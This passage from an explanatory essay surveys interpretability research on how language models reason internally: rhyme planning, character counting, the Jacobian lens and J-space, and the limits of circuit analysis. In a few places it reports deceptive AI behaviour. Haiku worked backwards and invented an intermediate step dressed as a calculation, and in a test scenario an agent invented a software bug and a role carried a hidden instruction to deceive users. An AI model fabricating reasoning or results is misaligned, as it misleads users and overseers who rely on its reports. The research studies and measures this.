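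A later experiment supports this distinction. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Earlier work had shown that the model adds 6 and 4 using dials based on 10, even though there are 12 months. The model answered 36.3% of the questions correctly and failed mostly when the total was more than 12. The researchers then trained it to place numbers more accurately on the dials, without training it on the answers, and its score rose to 73.3%. Ordinary training on answers gave 71.9%. When the researchers copied only the improved dial positions into the original model, it scored 37.3%. The dials clearly play some part in how the model adds, but the training must also have improved something outside them.

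### A rhyme chosen before its line

Lindsey and colleagues also used the carrot couplet to test Haiku, which rhymed "grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. This suggests that Haiku considered possible rhymes before writing the line, rather than writing most of it first. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time.

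The chosen word also affects the words that lead up to it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving animal. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the substitute layers may lack the relevant features.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses these two effects to define forward and backward planning. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the text before the word. If a model represents "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas" and then writes "is", it isn't planning backward, because it would have written "is" without that representation.

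Researchers tested Qwen-3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" before it can write "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" when it was needed, and suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. When writing couplets, even the larger Qwen models seldom planned far ahead, although they often identified a rhyme early.

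*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe can find information in an activation that the model barely uses. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models tested, probes could predict the rhyme from the activation at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activation with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of cases, though this figure comes from only five pairs of poems. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, because these models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line when producing the rhyming word.

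Qwen and Llama rely on a written token to keep track of the rhyme between steps, while Haiku and Gemma carry an unwritten choice through several forward passes, as the transformer's design allows. Haiku's choice is closely tied to a particular word, so the internal format is fairly word-like in this case. People can choose a rhyme first and write towards it, but that doesn't show that they usually do.

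### Counting characters on a curve

Many texts have a maximum line width, so a model predicting them has to determine when to start a new line. In an example from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. With a space, the word "tin" would bring it to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51. A person can see that a word won't fit, but Haiku receives only token numbers, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens.

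The researchers found ten features that each respond to a range of positions in the line, for example from 35 to 55 characters or from 45 to 65. Together they mark out a continuous curve in the model's activations. The curve twists through six dimensions, which account for 95% of the variation between average activations for counts from 1 to 150. This shape is a compromise between a straight line, which would put neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart reliably, and a separate direction for each count, which would require 150 dimensions.

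The model stores the width of earlier lines on a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when the current line is a particular distance from the limit. Several heads do this for different distances, and their combined output encodes how many characters remain. The model represents this number and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so later layers can use a linear boundary to separate words that fit from words that don't.

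To check this, Gurnee and colleagues changed the count without changing the text:

new activation = old activation − average for the old count + average for the new count

Making the change only within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model started a new line. The researchers also found sequences of characters that disrupt the counting, which they compare to visual illusions.

This case is the clearest evidence in this section that the internal format needn't be word-like. The count varies continuously, and the model compares two counts by rotating a curve. The curve can also be described as ten overlapping features, but these are approximate coordinates rather than a vocabulary. Although the count lies on a curve, a linear probe accounted for 98.5% of its variation, so the probe result alone could mislead a researcher into thinking that the model stores the count along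 a straight line.

People don't seem to do the task this way, since they can see the page. The closest biological parallel is place cells, neurons in mammals that respond when the animal is in a particular location. The model's features also cover wider ranges at higher counts, much as people's sense of number becomes less precise for larger numbers.

Models don't represent every ordered quantity this way. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three smaller models. They found them for quantities the model could work out from nearby tokens. When the model had to combine information from different positions or understand the text's meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

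### Logic without written steps

The prompts about A, B and C come from Chen and colleagues' study of whether models follow an orderly procedure when they have to answer a logic problem immediately. They tested four models on 11 rules of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Some problems needed one step and others needed two.

Researchers replaced the activations for each part of the prompt with an average, one layer at a time, and measured how much this damaged the answer. The facts ("A is True") mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the final question in late layers. This sequence could reflect the order of the text, so they also put the expression before the facts. The stages moved closer together, but their order stayed the same. Patching showed that the information collects at the last token of each part, such as the truth value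 at the end of a fact. On two-step problems, the models also kept using the facts in late layers.

Some of these results may reflect lucky guesses. The experiment used only pairs of prompts for which a model got both answers right, which happened 75% of the time with Qwen3-8B but only 35% with Mistral-7B when the facts came first. Guessing would produce two right answers 25% of the time, so the results for Qwen are more convincing.

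The study supports the same answer to the between-steps question as the Dallas case, since the models can solve two-step problems before writing anything. It gives less evidence about the internal format. It shows at which layers the expression matters, but not whether the model applies a rule for "or", checks the possible cases or recognises a familiar pattern. Psychologists have debated roughly the same alternatives for people, and fMRI is too slow to show whether the human brain goes through similar stages within a second or two.

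### Longer reasoning

All of these traces concern a single answer or a short line of text. Recent models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and researchers have only begun to trace this kind of reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues give one short example, in which Haiku already had a target answer. Its written steps looked like a calculation, but the graph showed the model working backwards from the target to invent an intermediate value that would lead to it.

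*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a chain of thought and builds a compact graph for each sentence. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how much each written step affects the probability of later ones in four reasoning models, and finds that the first and last steps have a special influence. Its method uses only the text, so it can show that one step depends on another but not how the model computed either.

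One obstacle is the time tracing takes. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a graph for one simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on a powerful AI chip. At that rate, tracing every token of a 12,000-token chain of thought would take one chip more than five months. More chips would shorten this, but someone would still have to interpret 12,000 graphs. Patel and colleagues automated this part for 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia and had another model pick out the interesting ones. *ADAG* (2026) also automates the labelling, and it builds its graphs from neurons, so it doesn't require training substitute layers.

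Researchers have traced single answers by 2026 models, such as Claude Opus 4.6's answer in the test with the rigged tool. No one appears to have published a circuit for a long chain of thought by such a model, so it is still unclear how much of the computation passes through the text rather than through activations on the problems where these models write most.

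## Word-linked representations in silent reasoning

An attribution graph takes a long time to build and covers only one prompt. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a much quicker way to read a model's intermediate results. They also found that when Claude models solve a problem in several steps without writing anything, the intermediate results act mainly through directions that each correspond to a single token, such as "spider" or "42". That would make the representations in silent reasoning more word-like than the curve Haiku uses to count characters.

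### Global workspace theory

The idea behind the study comes from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information from one processor reaches the others only by entering a small-capacity workspace, which broadcasts it widely. A person can then describe the information, hold it in mind, reason with it and use it for a new purpose. Most of what the brain does, such as keeping the body upright or parsing a sentence, never enters the workspace.

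Anthropic invited experts to comment on its study, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop a version of global workspace theory that specifies which neurons form the workspace. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe neurons with long-range connections that amplify one representation and share it across the cortex. The theory is meant to explain consciousness, but in the Anthropic study Gurnee and colleagues use it only as a list of functions and take no position on whether models have experiences.

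A model that has inferred that a text is about France may later need the country's capital, language or currency. Storing "France" in a format that many parts of the network can read would therefore help, even though nobody designed transformers to have such a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for representations that the model could put into words, then tested whether these had the other functions of a workspace.

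### The Jacobian lens

A tiny change to a model's activation h at one layer passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at the same position and at later ones. If the change is small enough, its effect on a final vector is the change multiplied by the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives. Multiplying that effect by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the change makes more or less likely.

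In a single text, this effect combines the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that text happens to require. The researchers therefore average the Jacobian over 1,000 texts, all starting positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

For example, a change along one direction might raise the score of "spider" by 2, 3, 1 and 2 in four texts, an average of 2. A change along another direction might raise it by 8 in the first text but lower it by 3, 2 and 3 in the others, an average of 0. Only the first change makes the model more likely to say "spider" in general.

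The Jacobian lens reads an activation with the formula

p = softmax(W N(Jh))

where N and W are the model's final rescaling and unembedding. Leaving out J gives the logit lens. The researchers also compared it with the tuned lens, whose matrix is fitted to the model's final prediction. In one example, the answer was "red" and the unstated link was Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from early on, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

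Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation in another invited commentary. He argues that a matrix fitted to predictions learns everything that tends to accompany a concept, including what later layers will compute from it. A tiny change to the activation is too small to trigger those later computations, so its effects reflect what the activation contains now.

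In the first third of the layers, the lens mostly gives noise, and in the last few it gives the next token. Between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model, it often gives concepts that are neither in the text nor about to appear in it. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in several layers in the middle of the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". The model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

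These readings are weaker evidence of deliberate control than they seem, because just mentioning a concept in the prompt was almost as effective as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. The concept appeared less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant.

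### Why the J-space is not a subspace

At each layer, every token has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than entries in an activation, and adding and subtracting multiples of these vectors can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of activations that one can build by adding positive multiples of a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25.

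The triangle used earlier to explain superposition can show why the J-space isn't a subspace. Suppose the only tokens have the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), and we can use only one at a time. The J-space then consists of three rays from the centre. It contains A and B but not their sum, (0.5, 0.87), which lies between two rays. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its members. If we could use two directions at a time, the J-space would fill the plane. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, combinations of 25 directions still leave out most possible activations.

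The researchers chose 25 because, in the middle layers, adding more J-lens vectors typically improved the reconstruction of an activation no more than adding random directions did. An activation's J-space part is the point in the J-space closest to it, and the remainder is what is left over. The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain. Features in the remainder tend to concern syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

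### Replacing an unspoken step

One of the test prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appears in the lens readings from the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model uses it, the researchers exchanged the strength of "spider" in the activation, a, with the strength of "ant", b:

new h = h + (b − a) × spider direction + (a − b) × ant direction

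If a is 4 and b is 0.5, this removes 3.5 units of "spider" and adds 3.5 units of "ant", leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 such questions, swapping the unspoken step produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This swap took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answers themselves. If it had worked only because the direction for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

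The researchers also tested whether the model relies on the J-space part of a concept or on the rest. To represent each unspoken step without using the lens, they averaged the activations from several prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all the steps. They then split this representation into its J-space part and the remainder and swapped each separately. They ran a similar test on a simpler task, in which the model silently chose an item from a category, such as sports, and then named it.

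| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five most probable when naming | New answer ranked first on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, the researchers kept the strengths of the relevant J-lens vectors at their original values, so the swap couldn't change them in later layers. Most of the remainder's effect then disappeared, which means the remainder had worked mainly by causing later layers to rebuild the J-space part. On the two-step questions, the J-space part produced most of the effect, although it typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance in the concept's representation.

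The results for naming are less surprising than those for two-step questions, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. Adding the direction for "ant" should by definition make the model more likely to output "ant", but the definition doesn't imply that the model will output "6".

The same objection applies to the experiments on injected concepts. The researchers told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it noticed. When they added the direction for "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it named lightning in its report, but not before. This worked for most of the concepts they tried, whereas adding the remainder of a concept rarely worked. The model can therefore sometimes report an internal state correctly, but the experiment used states the researchers had selected for being reportable.

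The report also depends on attention heads that copy J-space contents between positions. When the researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that do this best, correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce correct reports.

A workspace should also let many processes use the same information. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in four questions. The model then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. But in the full results, 76 of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded and none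 of the number-word swaps did.

Swaps mostly failed when the original concept's J-lens vector was weak before the swap. For small numbers, this could mean that the model computes with them outside the J-space or represents them in directions that don't match the number tokens. So the evidence for a shared, word-linked format is strong for countries but weak for small numbers.

### Three calculations in one forward pass

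The lens worked better on a longer calculation with larger numbers. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it answered 49 without writing any steps. In the lens readings at the last position, 21 ranked first about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 near the end. Adding an activation difference that represented another number changed the answer only at the corresponding depth, so the order of the readings matches the order in which the model uses the numbers.

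The researchers also built an attribution graph for this sum in Sonnet 4.5, with J-lens vectors in place of the usual features. It included a direction for "doubled", which suggests that the model had combined the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation. They tested this with more swaps:

| Original | Replacement | Calculation this implies | Model's new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
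| 21 | 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| doubled | tripled | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The first two swaps inserted the same number but led to different answers, because the model still had to double the number in the second case. This is good evidence that the J-space holds intermediate results that later layers use in calculations. The third swap shows that the J-space can also hold an operation.

But the lens didn't show the whole calculation. Swapping 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently happened outside the J-space. Swapping the final 7 made the corresponding answer more likely, but not the most likely. Perhaps the model had merged the plus sign and the 7 into a single operation, comparable to "doubled", but no single token means "add 7". Most of the influence on the answer went through parts of the activations that the lens doesn't match to tokens.

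This might explain why models describe their own arithmetic badly. Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths but described carrying the 1. If an addition happens outside the J-space, the model may have access to the result but not the method. Dehaene and Naccache suggest a parallel with people, whose accurate introspection is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thought, though they say the evidence for models isn't yet sufficient.

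### Work that bypasses the J-space

If the J-space works like the workspace in the theory, routine tasks shouldn't need it. To test this, the researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language and replaced that language with another in the J-space while the model read the question. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model answered that the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and asked for the word for "hello", it gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola".

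When asked to continue the passage, however, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. It also detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens readings about equally often in all the tasks, but replacing it affected only the tasks in which the model had to name the language or reason with it. Like a successful probe, a lens reading therefore doesn't show that the model is using a concept.

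A second experiment used line lengths, which Haiku represents on a curve when it decides where to break a line. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages of several lines and set three tasks. They also replaced every number in the forties in the J-space with the corresponding number in the sixties:

| Task | Number tokens in the lens readings | Effect of the replacement in one example |
|---|---|---|
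| Continue the text with correct line breaks | None | None |
| Say how many characters a line contains | At 20 positions | "46" became "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | "F" became "S" |

All three tasks require the line's length, but the length enters the J-space only when the model has to output it or derive something else from it, such as that "forty-six" starts with F. The same information can therefore be available in two formats, only one of which involves words. This suggests that the format of internal reasoning depends on the task as well as on the model.

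An instruction can also change the J-space without changing the other format. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was in Python, "python" became much stronger in the lens readings. But the reading from a Python probe that excluded the J-space hardly changed, although real Python code affected it strongly. The model apparently kept representing the code it had been given, while "python" entered its J-space as something to imagine.

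The researchers then removed J-space contents more broadly, taking out the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was already likely to produce next. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Sonnet's scores hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and extracting answers from a passage. It did worse on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did with its J-space intact.

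On school maths problems, removing J-space contents hurt the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that writing an intermediate result down means the model no longer has to hold it in the J-space. Similarly, people in the aphasia studies and the experiments on counting without number words used digits or objects to store what they couldn't keep in words.

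However, the comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers left alone the directions of tokens the model was likely to write next. They would have kept the direction for "42" when the model was about to write it, but removed it when the model had to keep 42 in mind without writing it. The result is still consistent with written tokens and the J-space serving the same function, but this exception for likely tokens makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from writing.

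### Whether the lens finds words or imposes them

The J-space is token-based in an unusual sense. Each of its directions is indexed by a token, but that token, like "spider", needn't be in the input or be the next one in the output. These experiments agree with the Dallas experiment on the between-steps question and add evidence about the internal format. But the lens describes every activation with tokens, so its readings would look like words even if the model's concepts were nothing like words.

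The interventions are better evidence that the J-lens vectors are more than a convenient description, because intervening on them affects two-step answers more than intervening on the larger remainder does. The line-break task also shows that the lens doesn't put everything into words, since it returned no number tokens while the model was keeping count.

If models reason silently with things they might say, then changing what a model would say if asked should also change how it behaves when it isn't asked. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by interrupting Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asking it to reflect, and training it to give answers based on ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. Training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07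 on a scale from 0 to 1.

After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens readings before the model wrote anything. Removing the directions for such words raised the score to 0.22 but had no effect on the untrained model. In a second test, the model was given a role that contained a hidden instruction to deceive users. Training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions raised it only to 0.23. The training therefore worked partly through directions found with the lens and partly through something else.

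These findings don't show that single tokens are the right units. "Photosynthesis" consists of several tokens, so the Jacobian lens can show only a fragment, "phot". The researchers built a second lens from about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged activations from passages that led up to it without using it, then adjusted the result to make it as distinctive as possible. With this lens, they could detect "photosynthesis" as a whole word. They also used it to replace the model's representation of Tchaikovsky with that of Beethoven in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, which changed the answer from Russian to German. Swapping only the first fragments of the two names did not have this effect.

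The Jacobian lens did much worse as the word for the unspoken step grew in length, up to four tokens, while the word-based lens did about equally well at every length. A concept such as Tchaikovsky therefore seems to have its own direction, however the tokenizer splits the name. But the word-based lens also started from a list of words, so it couldn't have found a concept that has no name.

Some evidence also suggests that the concepts aren't tied to one language. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the lens readings. Replacing "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). As with the French "fleur", the model may be translating through English or using a concept that belongs to no language.

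Other readings favour the second explanation. The researchers applied the lens to a feature that helps the model write the French word for water. The direction that activates the feature corresponds to "water", "água", "eau" and other translations, as well as to common French words. The direction it adds to the residual stream corresponds to "eau" and fragments that begin with "ea". The feature seems to combine a concept of water with the information that the text is in French to produce a word.

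Nanda explains how such concepts could come to line up with tokens even though they aren't words themselves. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as basketball and Chicago before it is clear which of them the text will require. Many later computations might use "basketball", so it makes sense for all of them to read it from the same direction. Any direction would work if every part of the network used it. But one common use of the concept is to produce the word "basketball", so during training the shared direction may drift towards the one that produces that word.

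Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that the format comes from what a model has to produce. If so, models that generate images should develop a visual part of the workspace, but the researchers don't report testing this. People produce movements as well as speech, which would help explain why much of their conscious thought is visual or spatial, as it seemed to be in Shepard and Metzler's rotation task.

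The lens also doesn't show how concepts fit together. A reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model represents that spiders have eight legs. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, point out in their commentary that a model might have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. The Jacobian lens could show "dog" for both. A language of thought requires structure that distinguishes such roles. The J-space experiments therefore provide evidence of discrete, replaceable concepts in some tasks, but little evidence of a grammar.

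### Replication and disagreement

Nanda's team repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company, and confirmed the core claims, so the finding is not specific to Claude or to Anthropic's training. The team also has preliminary evidence of tokens that represent a comment on the text rather than something in it. When the model reads an ambiguous sentence, Chinese characters for "what does this mean" become active and seem to affect how it interprets the sentence.

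Nanda thinks the evidence is overwhelming that language models have a working memory of intermediate results, but he is less convinced by the details of its structure, which may vary between models. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and report others that aren't there, and would use it to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them. He has no strong view on whether the J-space resembles the workspace in the human brain.

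Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that the term "workspace" can conflate. The weakest is that a model has some representations that it can report and reason with flexibly. A stronger one is that these form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control which representations enter it and what effects they have. The strongest is that the stream also connects separate specialised modules, as it does in people according to global workspace theory. They judge the evidence strong for the weakest claim, and suggestive but inconclusive for a unified stream.

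Some of the evidence could follow from how the researchers chose the directions. J-lens vectors have unusually strong connections to the rest of the network. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward layer amplifies them up to about ten times as much as random directions. But the lens selects directions that affect the output, so they should also have large effects inside the model. Each direction could produce these effects separately from the others and still appear in the lens.

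The weakest claim is enough for the question of how models reason. If a model answers "6" because "ant" has replaced "spider", the intermediate result was in a word-linked format, even if it shared no mechanism with the results of other tasks. A unified stream would matter more for comparing models with people, who have trouble thinking about several unrelated things at once.

Dehaene and Naccache are more confident that the parallel with the brain is close. They are particularly interested in the lens readings, which tend to have a few very high scores and many low ones. They think human thought depends on a system of symbols that the brain imitates with continuous activity, and that such an imitation should produce this pattern. Their hypothesis is close to Fodor's language of thought. But doubling the strength of the swaps made more of them succeed, so the model's concepts seem to be graded,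 as they were in the Texas experiment.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether information enters the J-space suddenly, as it seems to enter human awareness. They replaced the name of a country in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a mixture of the vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, they usually settled on one country, even when the mixture was balanced. The J-space part of the activations settled slightly earlier and more sharply than the rest, but the sudden shift occurred in both.

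Several active directions can belong to one idea, so 25 of them don't necessarily mean that a model has a much larger capacity than people, who can usually hold only three or four items in working memory. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens readings at any time, and only one or two in a single layer. When it read a long list of animals, nearly all of them appeared once it had read the first few, including animals it hadn't reached yet. The model was apparently representing the category, which the lens could show only as individual animal names.

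Anthropic's summary describes the J-space as similar, in a sense, to how some people think in words. However, inner speech produces words one after another, usually with some grammar, whereas the J-space holds a group of related words at once, in no known order.

The clearest difference from the brain is recurrence. In people, loops between brain areas can sustain and develop a thought for as long as necessary without words. In a standard transformer, the J-space can support only as many steps as fit into the middle layers before the model has to write a token. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing tokens and reading them back could count as part of the workspace. On that view, a model can also reason for as long as necessary, but with a narrow bottleneck after every forward pass.

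## How far interpretability can identify an algorithm

The intervention experiments show that unwritten intermediate results, such as "Texas", "spider" and 42, affect a model's answers. Saying that the model follows a particular algorithm is a stronger claim, because it requires knowing every step and where in the network each one happens. A different algorithm might fit the same results. One way to judge whether a method can support such a claim is to try it on a machine people already understand.

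### A microprocessor with a known design

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. The chip's designers combined 3,510 transistors into logic gates, combined the gates into adders and registers (small stores for numbers), and used these to build a machine that carries out one instruction at a time. A good method should recover at least part of this organisation. The researchers treated three early video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

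They first removed each transistor in turn and checked whether three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 were necessary for only one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, which some games need and others don't, but someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

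Other methods were misleading too. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none was directly involved in setting it. An analysis of which regions influence which correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but this explains little about how the chip computes.

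The pixel result resembles a probe that finds information a model doesn't use. Removing transistors resembles switching off neurons, though Jonas and Kording say it might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. Researchers who study language models can also replace one intermediate result with another and predict the new answer, as they did with Texas and California. A similar test on the chip would be to put a different number in a register and check whether the sum changed to match. Jonas and Kording didn't try this, so their results are stronger evidence against observation and removal than against well-chosen swaps.

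### Many explanations for one network

Even swaps may not single out one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two middle layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned "exclusive or", where the output is on when exactly one input is on.

The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. First, they searched for parts of the network that gave the right answers on their own, then worked out which logic gate each neuron could represent. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. Second, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that behaved like its intermediate values when they swapped activations between inputs. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways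 to match them perfectly to the network, with at least one match for each algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues then trained many more networks on various logic functions. As the middle layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These totals overstate the number of different algorithms, because they count the same algorithm again when it appears in a different set of neurons. Networks that had to learn up to four functions at once had fewer explanations per function, so a language model, which has to do many tasks, might also have fewer rival explanations. But size and realistic data alone don't guarantee a single explanation. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

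Two explanations of the same network can both pass the same test. For example, suppose a network uses three neurons to turn on a lamp when exactly one of two switches is up. Neuron A is active when only the first switch is up, B when only the second is up, and C when both are up. The lamp comes on if A + B is greater than 0.5.

| First switch | Second switch | A | B | C | A + B + C | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
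| Down | Down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| Up | Down | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | On |
| Down | Up | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | On |
| Up | Up | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Off |

One explanation is that the network checks for "only the first or only the second", which it represents with A and B. Another is that it checks for "at least one, but not both", with A + B + C representing "at least one" and C representing "both". Both explanations fit every row.

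The second explanation also passes a swap test. It predicts that, with both switches up, the lamp will come on if we change "both" from 1 to 0 and keep "at least one" at 1. To do this, we have to lower C by 1 and raise A + B by 1, which keeps the total the same. The lamp comes on, but only because we raised A + B, since C isn't connected to the lamp. If we remove C, the lamp still works correctly, but A + B + C is now 0 when both switches are up, so it no longer represents "at least one". This result favours the first explanation.

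Adding three numbers is a simple way to match neurons to the steps of an algorithm, but the test can become uninformative when the matching is more complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. They also tried this on language models with random weights, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The models couldn't do the task, but with a flexible enough matching, the swaps still produced the algorithm's predicted results 100% of the time.

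A successful swap is therefore evidence for an algorithm only if the matching is simple enough that the swap could have failed. Nobody has a principled rule for how simple the matching must be. Requiring each step to correspond to a direction rules out the extreme cases, but it could also rule out true explanations if models store some information in more complicated ways. Encouragingly, Sutter and colleagues found that the matching needed for a perfect score became simpler as the models trained. So researchers could compare how complicated the matching has to be for a trained model and for a random one.

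### Different circuits, perhaps the same algorithm

Tests on the same sentences about Mary and John show that larger models don't have unique circuits either. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do the task alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet GPT-2 got every sentence right with either set. The researchers switched off everything else in these tests, so the results show that each set can do the task alone, but not how much the intact model relies on it.

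Different connections can carry out the same algorithm, just as different chips can run the same program. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. Circuits found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. The same tests did detect the difference when the researchers trained small models to use two different rules.

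*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, varied seven choices that researchers have to make in such an analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether two circuits implement the same algorithm. How strictly they test a circuit also matters. Makou's team found that keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

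This uncertainty matters less for the between-steps question than for the internal-format question. When researchers replaced an unwritten intermediate result in the Dallas experiment, the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Explanations that disagree about how the model got from Texas to Austin must all account for that change.

### Errors in substitute models

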